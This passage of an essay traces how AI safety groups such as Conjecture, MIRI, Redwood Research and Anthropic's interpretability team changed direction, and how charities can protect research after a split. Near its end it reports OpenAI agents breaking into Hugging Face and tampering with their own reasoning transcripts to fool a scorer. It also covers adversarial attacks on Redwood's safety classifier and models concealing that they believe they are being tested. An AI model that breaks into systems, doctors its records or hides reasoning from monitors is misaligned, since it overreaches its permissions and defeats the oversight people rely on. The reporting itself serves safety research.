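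Reliability would also leave some safety problems unsolved. Leahy conceded, in an interview that Antoine Buteau summarizes, that a bounded system would not refuse a harmful instruction. He also warned that people could remove its limits or place it inside a program that kept giving it new tasks. The language model inside each component would be as hard to understand as any other, so to be sure of its limits, engineers would need something like the interpretability research that Conjecture was leaving behind.

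### From an alignment plan to business software

Conjecture's description of its work kept changing after the proposal:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | The founders start with interpretability, simulators and an incubator |
| Late summer 2022 | They have the first ideas for cognitive emulation |
| November 2022 | They choose a single agenda and start a product team |
| February 2023 | They publish the cognitive emulation proposal |
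| February 2024 | Leahy declares the company "all in" on it and mentions its first business customers |
| December 2024 | Leahy and Alfour present a plan for "cognitive software" |
| 2025 | The company turns to a product as money runs short |
| March 2026 | Leahy announces that Conjecture is drawing to a close |

By 2024 Conjecture presented its safety research and its commercial plan as the same thing. Leahy described cognitive emulation as the AI that businesses wanted to buy, because they needed systems that followed instructions reliably. If he was right, researchers would not have to compete with the product team for time, since every improvement to the product would also be progress on control. Ought's staff had made a similar argument for Elicit.

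The December roadmap moved further towards ordinary software engineering. Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, defined cognitive software as a program for tasks that people can do from written instructions but conventional code can't, such as those one might write down for an intern. They compared AI development with work on Oracle's database. A former Oracle programmer had described code so tangled that engineers had to run millions of tests after each change and then fix whatever had broken. Leahy and Alfour argued that AI developers were worse off because they could not even test the parts of a neural network separately.

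Their underlying argument was that engineers normally have to understand a machine better before they can make it more powerful, while AI developers can make a model more powerful by adding data and computing power, without learning why it works. This is a serious argument for modular AI, and it follows from Conjecture's original concern with control. But it concerns how to build software, and a company could succeed at that without learning whether the same methods would control a system more capable than its builders.

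### The outside critique of 2023

In June 2023 two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture. They thought all its public research together fell short of one workshop paper, a fairly modest standard in machine learning. In their view, the simulator essay was useful to newcomers but mostly repeated what other researchers already thought, and it offered no rigorous argument or experiment to support its boldest claims. They also said Conjecture had released too little detail about cognitive emulation for outsiders to judge it.

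They also objected to the company's growth from four people in late 2021 to at least 22. They argued that a research group that has not yet found a promising direction should stay small, because in a larger group managers spend more time managing and staff become attached to their own projects. They estimated that a third of the staff were working on products. One product, Verbalize, was a transcription service that entered a market with several established competitors. They advised Conjecture to concentrate on one activity, for example technical research, and to keep its product and governance teams small or consider doing without them.

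Some of the critique concerned Leahy's conduct and relied on confidential sources, so readers could not check it. The criticisms of the research are easier to assess, and Conjecture had already made several of them itself.

Conjecture's leaders called the post a hit piece. They agreed that their research output had been weak, but said the critics had drawn on outdated plans and on confidential discussions with grantmakers connected to FTX. The critics answered that more than 90% of their material was public information or their own opinion. Conjecture's leaders did not address the criticisms one by one in their reply, and they invited the critics to rewrite the post as questions.

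In the discussion that followed, a reader defended Conjecture's strategy of trying many risky ideas quickly, arguing that if most such ideas are bound to fail, early failures are weak evidence about the team, and punishing them will push researchers towards small, safe projects. Another reader replied that donors still need some reason to expect a particular team to succeed eventually. Both points seem right. The defence is stronger for the interpretability research, which had results to build on, than for cognitive emulation, whose central claim outsiders could not test.

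### Where the interpretability researchers went

By the time of the critique, many of the interpretability researchers had left. The people who wrote as janus left in late 2022, and the others left after Conjecture moved to cognitive emulation. They included Lee Sharkey, who had helped with the polytope research and was lead author on a post about sparse autoencoders.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe the activity inside a language model as a combination of a few items from a very long list. If it works, each item has one meaning, even though each neuron has several. Sharkey helped found Apollo Research in 2023, and researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere soon used sparse autoencoders on much larger models. The interpretability part of Conjecture's founding agenda therefore continued elsewhere, with some of the same people.

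This makes Conjecture's decision look premature in hindsight. In its November 2022 retrospective, Conjecture reported that its interpretability team had learned more in the previous two months than in the first six, and had several interesting results on the way. Its leaders switched agendas just as the interpretability work was speeding up. They may still have been right by their own standard, since sparse autoencoders have not made it possible to guarantee that a model is safe. But a company with more patience or money would have had good reason to continue.

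### How ControlAI began

Conjecture's founders at first doubted that they could do much to slow AI development or get developers to coordinate. By November 2022 they had changed their minds, and Leahy soon became a prominent campaigner. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. According to Antoine Buteau, Leahy used remarks at the House of Lords that year to propose making developers liable for the harm their systems cause, limiting the computing power used to train a model, and testing whether companies could shut down a powerful system.

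The priorities of Conjecture's leaders had changed considerably by June, when they argued in a reply to critics that anyone who wanted to stop the race between AI companies should push for a ban on *superintelligence* (AI far more capable than people) and oppose the companies trying to build it. That is now ControlAI's main aim.

Andrea Miotti, who had worked on policy at Conjecture, founded ControlAI as a nonprofit in 2023 with the support of Conjecture's founders. Longterm Wiki's *Personnel*, a database entry that an AI model checked, lists Leahy as a co-founder from November 2023, while other accounts call him an adviser until 2026. He was working with ControlAI by the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

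The available evidence suggests that ControlAI was a new organization founded by colleagues, not a formal spin-out. *2 Years*, Leahy's review of Conjecture's achievements, was written only a few months after ControlAI started. It mentions advising politicians and influencing global policy, but not ControlAI. Conjecture's *Our Story* doesn't mention ControlAI either, and neither piece describes a transfer of staff, property or money. Conjecture also kept its own founders, investors and customers. Miotti's move was closest to a staff departure, although his former colleagues supported the new organization and kept working with it. In 2024, for instance, Miotti, Leahy and Alfour helped write *The Compendium*, an online book about the dangers of advanced AI.

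It is easier to establish that Conjecture and ControlAI shared people than that they shared money. If Conjecture paid some of ControlAI's early costs, the campaign may have directly reduced Conjecture's research budget. Even if Conjecture contributed only its leaders' time, the loss to its research could still have been large, though harder to see.

Conjecture's conflict of interest was a good reason to put its campaign in a separate body. The company was selling AI that it described as controllable while its leaders campaigned for restrictions on AI that nobody could control, so lawmakers could reasonably have suspected it of trying to create demand for its own product. The lobbying limits on US charities did not require the separation, because Conjecture was a company. Having Miotti run a separate nonprofit reduced the conflict, but some of it remained because Leahy worked for both organizations,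 just as some remained when Dan Hendrycks held shares in Gray Swan.

### What the campaign has achieved

ControlAI's early campaigns concerned laws that governments were already considering. In late 2023, EU negotiators were deciding whether the AI Act should impose duties on developers of *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. France, Germany and Italy preferred self-regulation. ControlAI campaigned for binding rules, and the final Act contains some. But the European Parliament had been demanding such rules for months, so ControlAI's contribution was probably small.

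The next campaign was about *deepfakes*, realistic but false images, video or sound of real people. Leahy argued that governments should regulate deepfakes before superintelligence, though the two seem only distantly related. A law that held only the person who made a deepfake responsible would give the tool's developer little reason to prevent it. If lawmakers accepted that developers should share liability for deepfakes, they would have a precedent for regulating more dangerous systems.

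In March 2025 ControlAI adopted a more direct approach, the Direct Institutional Plan. Campaigners would contact lawmakers and officials individually, explain the risk of extinction from superintelligence, and ask them to publicly support prohibiting it. The campaign can count how many do. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that scores of UK parliamentarians had joined a call to regulate the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* includes the story in its press coverage. Those parliamentarians were a noticeable minority of the nearly 1,500 members of the two houses.

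The signatures are good evidence that ControlAI can get politicians' attention, but weaker evidence that it can get its main policy adopted. That policy is a ban on superintelligence, which ControlAI is still asking governments for. Signing a statement is much easier for a lawmaker than voting for a law that large companies oppose, and a lawmaker can support regulating powerful AI without supporting a ban.

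In 2025 Leahy also urged a Canadian parliamentary committee to prevent superintelligence, both nationally and through international agreement. He became ControlAI's US director in 2026. None of this work is technical research, so Conjecture's research agenda did not move to ControlAI with him.

### The end of Conjecture

Leahy said in a March 2026 retrospective that Conjecture was winding down and that he would now work for ControlAI. According to Antoine Buteau's summary of the retrospective, Conjecture had turned to a product in 2025 while facing limited funding and commercial competition, and it ended after this change. Leahy had also concluded that society was developing new technology faster than the institutions needed to manage it, and he chose to work on policy next.

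Conjecture's website was slow to reflect this. In June 2026 it still described a dedicated team of researchers and engineers building Conjecture's vision of cognitive emulation. The newest article below that description was the roadmap from December 2024. The next was a transcript, published in February 2024, of a December 2022 discussion between Alfour and ARC's Paul Christiano. The third was Leahy's *2 Years*. None of the three reported an experiment.

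### Campaigning, money or a failed idea?

Conjecture gave up two research agendas. Miotti's organization, ControlAI, can't have caused the end of the first, interpretability, because that team was breaking up by June 2023, before ControlAI existed. Leahy was already giving many interviews and meeting policymakers, which must have taken time from managing research. But the company's own explanation, written in November 2022 before campaigning had become a large part of its work, was slow progress and a shortage of money.

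Leahy's campaigning is a more plausible reason for the end of cognitive emulation. He was running Conjecture while speaking to parliaments and advising ControlAI, and Conjecture's secrecy rules made him the only person with a full view of its projects. But he was still setting out technical plans with Alfour in December 2024, more than a year after ControlAI began, and he changed jobs only when Conjecture was closing. If ControlAI had been drawing him away from a healthy research programme, Alfour or a senior researcher would probably have taken over, as Jacob Hilton did at ARC, but the company closed instead. The campaign probably weakened the research somewhat, but Leahy seems to have moved to ControlAI after the research had already failed to find support.

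There is better evidence that money changed the work. Conjecture offered salaries competitive with large technology companies'. If each of its 22 people cost $250,000 a year, the $10 million it raised in 2022 would have lasted less than two years, even before computing costs. Its attempt to raise a larger sum from donors and investors sympathetic to AI safety had largely failed, according to its 2023 critics, and it then turned to ordinary venture capital. Over the following two years it built a transcription service, presented its safety agenda as business software, and finally turned to a product.

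The founders controlled the board, so investors couldn't overrule them, but they still had to persuade someone to fund the next year's salaries. Commercial investors would fund a product, while the donors who might have funded pure research had mostly declined. A nonprofit with the same staff and donors would also have run out of money, perhaps sooner. The evidence therefore fits a shortage of long-term funding better than investors forcing an unwilling company to abandon its research.

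Conjecture came under commercial pressure and trained its own language models, but it closed without becoming a leading developer. The critics had expected it to struggle to sell its products, decide that it needed larger models, and join the race it had set out to slow. Leahy and his co-founders deserve some credit for the outcome, because a struggling AI company has strong reasons to give up its principles to stay in business.

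It is harder to tell whether cognitive emulation failed as an idea. It had to be more reliable than a single general-purpose model, by enough to justify the work of building separate components. General-purpose models improved quickly throughout 2024 and 2025, and their developers had far more money, so even a sound method could have lost its customers. Buteau's summary mentions commercial competition, which fits that explanation but would also fit a method that never worked as well as Leahy had promised.

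Conjecture could have shown which of these possibilities was true by publishing how often its components failed, or by comparing a complete system with a general-purpose model on the same hundred-step task. Ought did publish a comparison like this for Elicit, including the cases where its favoured method barely helped. Without one from Conjecture, another group that wants to try cognitive emulation will first have to find out whether Conjecture's version ever worked.

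## What happened at organizations that changed direction without splitting?

Conjecture replaced its research agenda without splitting, then closed. Three groups that still exist also changed direction substantially without creating a separate entity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) moved from mathematics to advocacy, Redwood Research dropped two lines of technical work for a new one, and Anthropic's interpretability team stopped treating a complete explanation of neural networks as its main goal.

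### MIRI's mathematics of agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the problem of making such a machine safe. From about 2006 to 2012, it mostly built communities of people interested in the survival of humanity. MIRI (2024) recounted this history in its *Mission and Strategy Update*.

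Strictly speaking, MIRI abandoned its founding agenda within a few years, and was right to. In 2013 it began to concentrate on the research it became known for, *agent foundations*, which is the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner should think and act when it is part of the world it is thinking about. MIRI's researchers thought nobody could be confident in a superintelligent system without first understanding these basic questions. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares wrote the first technical agenda, and the forum post *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* introduced it to potential supporters.

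One of these questions is how to be uncertain about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs. The trillionth digit of pi follows from the definition of pi, so the reasoner must be certain of it. A computer that has not calculated the digit should give each possible value a probability of about 10%.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed a standard for such probabilities, called *logical induction*, which treats them as prices in a market. A contract pays $1 if a mathematical statement is true, and its price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. Suppose the market always charges 20 cents for a contract that pays if some distant digit of pi is a 7. A trader who sells these contracts collects 20 cents for each and pays out $1 on about one in ten, for an average profit of 10 cents. The prices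 meet the standard if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The researchers proved that an algorithm can meet this standard, though theirs is far too slow to use.

Another question was whether an AI system could trust a successor it built. Suppose a program will switch on its successor only if it can prove that the successor will act safely, and the successor uses the same rules of proof. The program must then prove that whatever those rules prove is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove this about its own rules, so the program can approve only successors that use weaker rules. MIRI's researchers looked for ways around this limit for years.

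### The undisclosed programme

Early in 2017, MIRI moved much of its effort to a new programme that needed more engineering. Donors responded well. By late December, MIRI had passed the last of its three fundraising targets and received the full $300,000 available from one matching scheme (MIRI, 2017).

In November 2018, MIRI published a longer explanation, *2018 Update*, in which it described its new directions in general terms, appealed for software engineers, and explained why it would no longer share results by default. MIRI aimed to hire ten new research staff in 2018 and 2019, and had added two by the time of its 2018 fundraiser.

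In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares, by then its executive director, wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". It was an attempt to find a new foundation, one that didn't rely on *gradient descent*, for AI that people could align. Gradient descent trains neural networks by making many small corrections. Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in the project to make it their main work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported this to supporters and added that MIRI was scaling back these directions and looking for others.

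MIRI admitted failure more plainly than most organizations do, but outsiders could learn almost nothing from the admission. Soares was unsure why the project had failed, and nobody else could tell whether the idea was bad or the team had carried it out badly, because MIRI had kept the results private. Outsiders later had the same problem with Conjecture because of its secrecy.

Agent foundations work continued through this period with less attention. MIRI kept the team at the same size in 2021 and 2022 but did not try to expand it. An employee giving a personal view to donors during the 2025 fundraiser called the team "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency (MIRI, 2025). The same employee thought a large research push had been the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing. The employee dated this push to 2020 and 2021, so it may not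 be the programme that Soares had already given up on.

### Policy first

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research. Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive the previous autumn, said MIRI had changed its strategy during 2023. Its main objective was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

Bourgon gave two main reasons. MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of them had expected. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was that human-level general AI was nine years away. The leaders had also become more hopeful about politics. Yudkowsky's call in TIME for a worldwide moratorium was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and Bourgon had watched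 US senators take notes while experts gave their odds of catastrophe. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work.

The announcement included an objection from Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, who wrote that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium and long term, and that it should hire more people for experimental work. Thiergart expected more from technical arguments addressed to regulators and AI companies than from philosophical arguments addressed to the public. Few organizations publish a colleague's disagreement when they announce a new strategy, and Thiergart's objection gave donors an alternative to consider.

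A reader of the announcement argued instead that the failure to find an original approach to alignment was weak evidence that the problem was too hard, because perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried and many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists had spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, and then Einstein made rapid progress without that assumption. On this view, MIRI should have funded researchers who thought differently from its founders. The argument is reasonable, but it supports funding new people more than keeping MIRI's existing team.

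### Did the research leave while the advocacy kept the name?

Bourgon announced that MIRI would continue its alignment research and expand the research team. MIRI again said in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it was continuing to support various technical research programmes. But MIRI and its agent foundations team parted ways that year, and the researchers set out to continue their work independently or with other organizations.

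By the end of May, MIRI (2024) was describing its change as a pivot to policy, communications and "technical governance research", which studies questions such as how a government could verify a halt to AI development. That December, a member of its communications team told a forum user that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

The four signs are therefore fairly clear for agent foundations at MIRI. The team had left. MIRI's end-of-year update described reserves that would last about two years, but MIRI was building new teams for its new strategy (MIRI, 2024), and leaders could spend the reserves on anything, so the money was not guaranteed for mathematics. New work on the old questions had to come from elsewhere. Power had shifted even earlier, since MIRI disclosed in January 2024 that both Soares and Yudkowsky thought humanity should not attempt technical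 alignment at its present level of ability. They hoped that people with enhanced intelligence would do it later. A research team is unlikely to last when its most influential colleagues hold that view, even if they praise its past work.

Some of the agenda continued outside MIRI. Abram Demski, a former member of the team, still published on agent foundations. In November 2025 he wrote about a theory of how a mind might organize information into concepts, developed by Sam Eisenstat, another former MIRI researcher. The theory is meant to explain when two minds will form the same concepts, which matters for understanding what an AI system is thinking about. Others trained at MIRI had moved further from its mathematics. Evan Hubinger, for example, whom MIRI's December 2020 newsletter lists as a researcher there, was working at Anthropic by 2026.

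In practice MIRI did divide, and the researchers left. The advocates kept the name, the reserves and the leaders who had founded the programme. This was harsher than a spin-out in one respect, because the mathematicians apparently left without a new organization of their own, whereas METR left ARC as a working institution that could hire staff and approach donors on its first day.

MIRI's leaders would not regard this as a betrayal. Bourgon wrote that MIRI was a group of people with a shared concern for the future, and that if one of its old strategies turned out to be wrong, "we should just ditch" it. That attitude let MIRI abandon its dangerous first aim in 2003, but it also meant that any research programme there could end if its leaders changed their views.

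### Redwood's search for a reliable filter

Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, started in 2021 by working on a practical version of the safety problem. Its co-founder Buck Shlegeris had worked at MIRI. In its first major project, Redwood tried to make a language model avoid one kind of behaviour with extreme reliability, as practice for preventing rare catastrophes in more powerful systems.

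Daniel Ziegler and colleagues reported the project in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). Their model continued short pieces of fiction and was not allowed to describe anyone being injured. A second model, the classifier, estimated the chance that a continuation contained an injury. If the estimate was too high, the system discarded the continuation and generated another.

The researchers then used *adversarial training*. They paid contractors to find passages that fooled the classifier, added these passages to its training data, and had the contractors look for more. They also built a tool that showed which words most affected the classifier's output and suggested replacements.

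| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a contractor to fool the classifier, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Attacks took about twice as long but were still possible within an hour. On ordinary passages, the filter cut the share of continuations with injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%, even without adversarial training. At that rate, a system that wrote a million continuations would still describe injuries in about 30 of them.

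Redwood first presented these results in an optimistic post, then added a note that the tone had been too positive. In a second post that September, Ziegler wrote that the team had hoped for a system in which no one could find a failure, and had fallen well short. Adversarial training had not reduced the rate of failures on ordinary passages or eliminated the most blatant failures. Ziegler did not claim this showed the method couldn't work, because the team might have made poor choices in training. This explanation was more useful than MIRI's in 2020 because another group could see Redwood's choices in the paper and try different ones.

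### Redwood's interpretability work

Redwood's other early programme was mechanistic interpretability. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model has to detect that John appears twice and output the other name.

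The researchers found 26 *attention heads*, components that move information between words, that were mostly responsible for the model choosing the right name. They sorted these into seven groups. Some heads detected the repeated name, some reduced later heads' attention to it, and some copied the remaining name into the answer. To test this account, the researchers disabled the model's other heads by replacing each one's output with its average. The 26 heads alone recovered 87% of the model's usual preference for the right name.

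This was among the most detailed explanations of a language model's behaviour at the time, but it covered only one grammatical task in a small model. Redwood also developed *causal scrubbing*, a stricter way to test an explanation. If an explanation implies that part of a network ignores a feature of the text, researchers can replace that part's activity with its activity on a different text. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before. Any drop in performance means the explanation left something out.

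Redwood never announced its move away from interpretability as clearly as Ziegler's retrospective did for the earlier change. Its staff explained their doubts piecemeal. For example, in a public discussion in December 2023, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Ryan Greenblatt argued that existing explanations captured too little of what models do. Greenblatt and Shlegeris also thought that a different kind of safeguard could reduce the danger without a fundamental advance in understanding models. Redwood now works mainly on *AI control*, which means designing and testing safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them.

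By the four signs, neither early method survived at Redwood as a programme of its own. The purpose behind the injury project did survive, because control research also places a check around an untrusted model and pays people to try to defeat that check. Redwood's leaders, budget and freedom to hire all stayed with that purpose. A donor who gave to Redwood in 2021 to prevent rare catastrophic failures would therefore have less reason to complain than one who gave for adversarial training and ended up funding different work.

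The people who left took their skills to larger groups. Ziegler co-authored Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, from May 2026. Arthur Conmy, who helped find the 26 attention heads, joined Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which later changed direction too.

### Anthropic stops trying to explain everything first

The history of Anthropic's interpretability team shows how a pivot works for one research group inside a much larger company. The team's long-term agenda was to understand neural networks fully by separating them into meaningful parts and describing how the parts interact. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recent breakthroughs had given this goal a real chance of success, but warned that AI was advancing faster than researchers' ability to understand it.

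Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on 3 December that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, and other developments had made the shift more urgent. Researchers need to investigate misbehaviour that has already happened, including attacks by AI systems on real computers. They may also lose their simplest means of supervision, reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

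The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports this concern. Staff from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and from the agents' message board. The agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them, and METR found successful small-scale tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators could not query the main model involved. Henry concludes that the model's internals went unread but concedes that the tools for reading such an episode are young. OpenAI believed that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

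The team also had a promising alternative to full understanding. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model. One receives the numbers that represent the model's internal activity and describes them in ordinary English. The other must reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activity.

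Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used this method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training rewards descriptions for helping the second copy, not for being true, so the researchers checked their findings by other means. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on tools like this, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

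### Who still works on full understanding?

The priorities in Lindsey's summary of the update are monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't express, tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, and basic science on how models think and generalize. Complete reverse-engineering is no longer among them, though some of the earlier work could still fit under basic science.

Parts of it continue in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which brings in outside researchers for limited periods. In June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) reported new work in *Circuits Updates* on sparse autoencoders, a technique that former Conjecture researchers had also helped develop. In October, also in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved a tool that estimates which concepts a model is representing midway through its calculations. The original version averaged measurements from many positions in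 a text, some of which were mostly noise. The new one groups similar activity and learns to ignore the groups that give poor readings. Both projects read out parts of a model's thinking without requiring a complete explanation of it.

Cammarata, at the AI start-up Goodfire, is a prominent defender of the more ambitious agenda. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers gave up on studying neurons directly because they misread the early evidence. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed to show that networks pack unrelated things together. Cammarata now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage.

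Cammarata also reports that almost no neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but that 99–100% are in a version with ordinary design improvements and the same size and training data. If something similar holds for the largest language models, Anthropic's team may have changed course too early, as Conjecture's leaders arguably did in 2022. Experts disagree about whether it holds. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. ARC's Jacob Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

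Goodfire may not remain independent. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying the company or forming a partnership with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. An acquisition could give Goodfire's research far more computing power, but it could also put the researchers under a chief executive with many other uses for them.

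The old agenda's position at Anthropic is therefore weaker than before. Outsiders can't see the team's budget, and the 3 December announcement is too recent to have affected publications. But the researchers still have their jobs and access to Anthropic's models, so the team could return to full reverse-engineering if the short-term methods fail. MIRI can't return to agent foundations in the same way unless it persuades people to come back.

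### Are pivots announced more openly than splits?

In principle, a pivot should force leaders to explain to researchers why their work matters less than it did, and to donors why the same organization is now raising money for something else. When an organization splits, its leaders can describe the new entity as growth and not mention the old research. The cases partly support this.

| Change | When it took place | Public explanation | Main reason given |
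|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood ends the injury project | 2022 | September 2022 | The system fell well short of its reliability target |
| MIRI puts policy first | 2023 | January 2024 | Alignment research was too slow, and governments were more receptive |
| Google DeepMind's interpretability team changes goals | 2025 | December 2025 | Work aimed directly at important problems seemed more useful |
| Anthropic's interpretability team changes goals | 2026 | December 2026 | Safety work needed usable tools soon |
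| Ought sells Elicit | September 2023 | September 2023 | Elicit could raise money and grow |
| METR leaves ARC | Late 2023 | September 2023 | Its incubation at ARC was ending |

The leaders who changed direction in place gave reasons about the research, which readers can dispute, as Thiergart disputed MIRI's and Cammarata disputes the reasons for giving up on neurons. The reasons for the two splits concern organization and money. They could be correct whether or not factored cognition worked or ARC's theorists were making progress, so they don't help a donor judge the research that stays behind.

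Google DeepMind's interpretability team provided some of the best evidence for a pivot. In March 2025 it published negative results on sparse autoencoders, which did worse than a much simpler method at recognizing harmful requests unlike those in the training data. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) then announced that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. A researcher who wanted to continue the old agenda could start from the negative results.

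But the organizations that split were quicker to tell the public. METR announced its departure from ARC before it happened, and Ought announced the sale when Elicit became independent. MIRI's leaders, Lindsey, and Nanda and colleagues described changes that had already happened over the previous year. A legal separation happens on a specific date, and customers, staff and funders need to know whom they are dealing with afterwards. A research group can change its priorities one project at a time and explain the pattern later, by which time donors may have paid for a year of work they didn't expect.

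An open announcement can also give people false reassurance. MIRI's January 2024 strategy update explained exactly why policy came first, but it also gave readers reason to expect that MIRI's research team would grow. Ought's directors forecast the fate of their founding research more accurately when they said in advance that Ought's own operations would be minimal. Conjecture never presented ControlAI as part of its own history, but in 2022, before the campaign group existed, it had been frank about the failure of its early research.

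Whether an organization explains a change of direction also depends on who can demand an explanation. MIRI asks the public for money, and during its 2025 fundraiser a prospective donor asked why anyone should donate to it rather than to other organizations. Anthropic's interpretability team, which has no donors to answer to, published its reasons voluntarily. The company could have moved the same researchers to product work without telling anyone outside.

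Pivots may be less open in general than they appear in this comparison. A split creates a second organization with its own website and staff, so outsiders notice it even if the leaders say little. The only sign of an unannounced pivot is a gradual change in what people publish, as with Redwood's interpretability work, and most such pivots are probably missing from comparisons like this one.

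## Can ownership, boards or contracts hold new work to the old mission?

When a charity's leaders move part of its work into a company, they can try to protect the founding research through the terms of the sale, a stake in the company, seats on the company's board, the company's stated purpose, or conditions on funding. Most of these safeguards protect something else, usually the charity's assets or a broadly worded mission. Ought had an independent valuation and directors with no stake in the buyer when it sold Elicit, but Ought's research still stopped.

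### Fair prices and disinterested directors

A US charity may not sell its assets to insiders for less than they are worth. If a founder pays a charity $6 million for software worth $10 million, federal tax law requires the founder to repay the $4 million difference and pay a 25% tax on it, or $1 million. The tax is much larger if the founder fails to repay. A state attorney general can also sue to recover the charity's property.

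Attorneys general have this job because a charity has no owners to complain. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. Attorney General Kathy Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser to review OpenAI's restructuring, and the review took more than a year. A state is unlikely to do that for a ten-person research group, so the directors of a small charity may be the only people who check the price.

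The rule also covers only what the charity owns. Luthien did not have to price a transfer of intellectual property when it became a company in 2026, because the founders had assigned theirs directly to the company. A charity also doesn't own its researchers' skills, so it can get a fair price for its software and still lose everyone who knows how to develop it.

Directors with no stake in the buyer make a fair price more likely, because they lose nothing by refusing a bad offer. They owe the charity loyalty and care, and an attorney general can enforce those duties. But they may honestly conclude, as Ought's directors did, that the company is the best way to pursue the mission. Once the sale closes, they have no say over the company unless they bargained for one.

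### What a stake in the company is worth

Shares let the charity keep benefiting after the sale if the company does well. In a hypothetical example, a research nonprofit owns 20% of a company worth $100 million, so its stake is worth $20 million on paper. The company then raises money twice by issuing new shares. Each time, the new investors receive a fifth of the enlarged company, and every earlier owner's percentage falls by a fifth.

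| | Nonprofit's share | Company value needed for a $20 million stake |
|---|---|---|
| At the split | 20% | $100 million |
| After the first round | 20% × 0.8 = 16% | $125 million |
| After the second round | 16% × 0.8 = 12.8% | $156.25 million |

Dilution doesn't necessarily make the nonprofit poorer. If the new money helps the company grow to $300 million, a 12.8% stake is worth $38.4 million. But the nonprofit can't use that stake to pay researchers until it sells shares or the company distributes profits. Young companies rarely distribute profits, and many restrict the sale of their shares.

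A stake can also bring in much less than its percentage suggests, because investors in start-ups usually have the right to be repaid first. Suppose the new investors put in $50 million and the company is later sold for $60 million. They take $50 million, and the earlier owners divide the other $10 million. The nonprofit holds a fifth of the earlier owners' combined stake (12.8 of 64 percentage points), so it receives $2 million. If it had received 12.8% of the full sale price, it would have got $7.7 million.

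The largest real stake of this kind belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with about $140 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $27 billion in shares. It awarded about $41 million in grants that year, roughly $1 for every $4,000 of its year-end assets.

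The comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation received the stake only in late October. In March 2026 its chair was still describing how it was starting to use the money (Bret Taylor, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, 2026). Some of the possible gain is also a long way off, since the Foundation will receive significant additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

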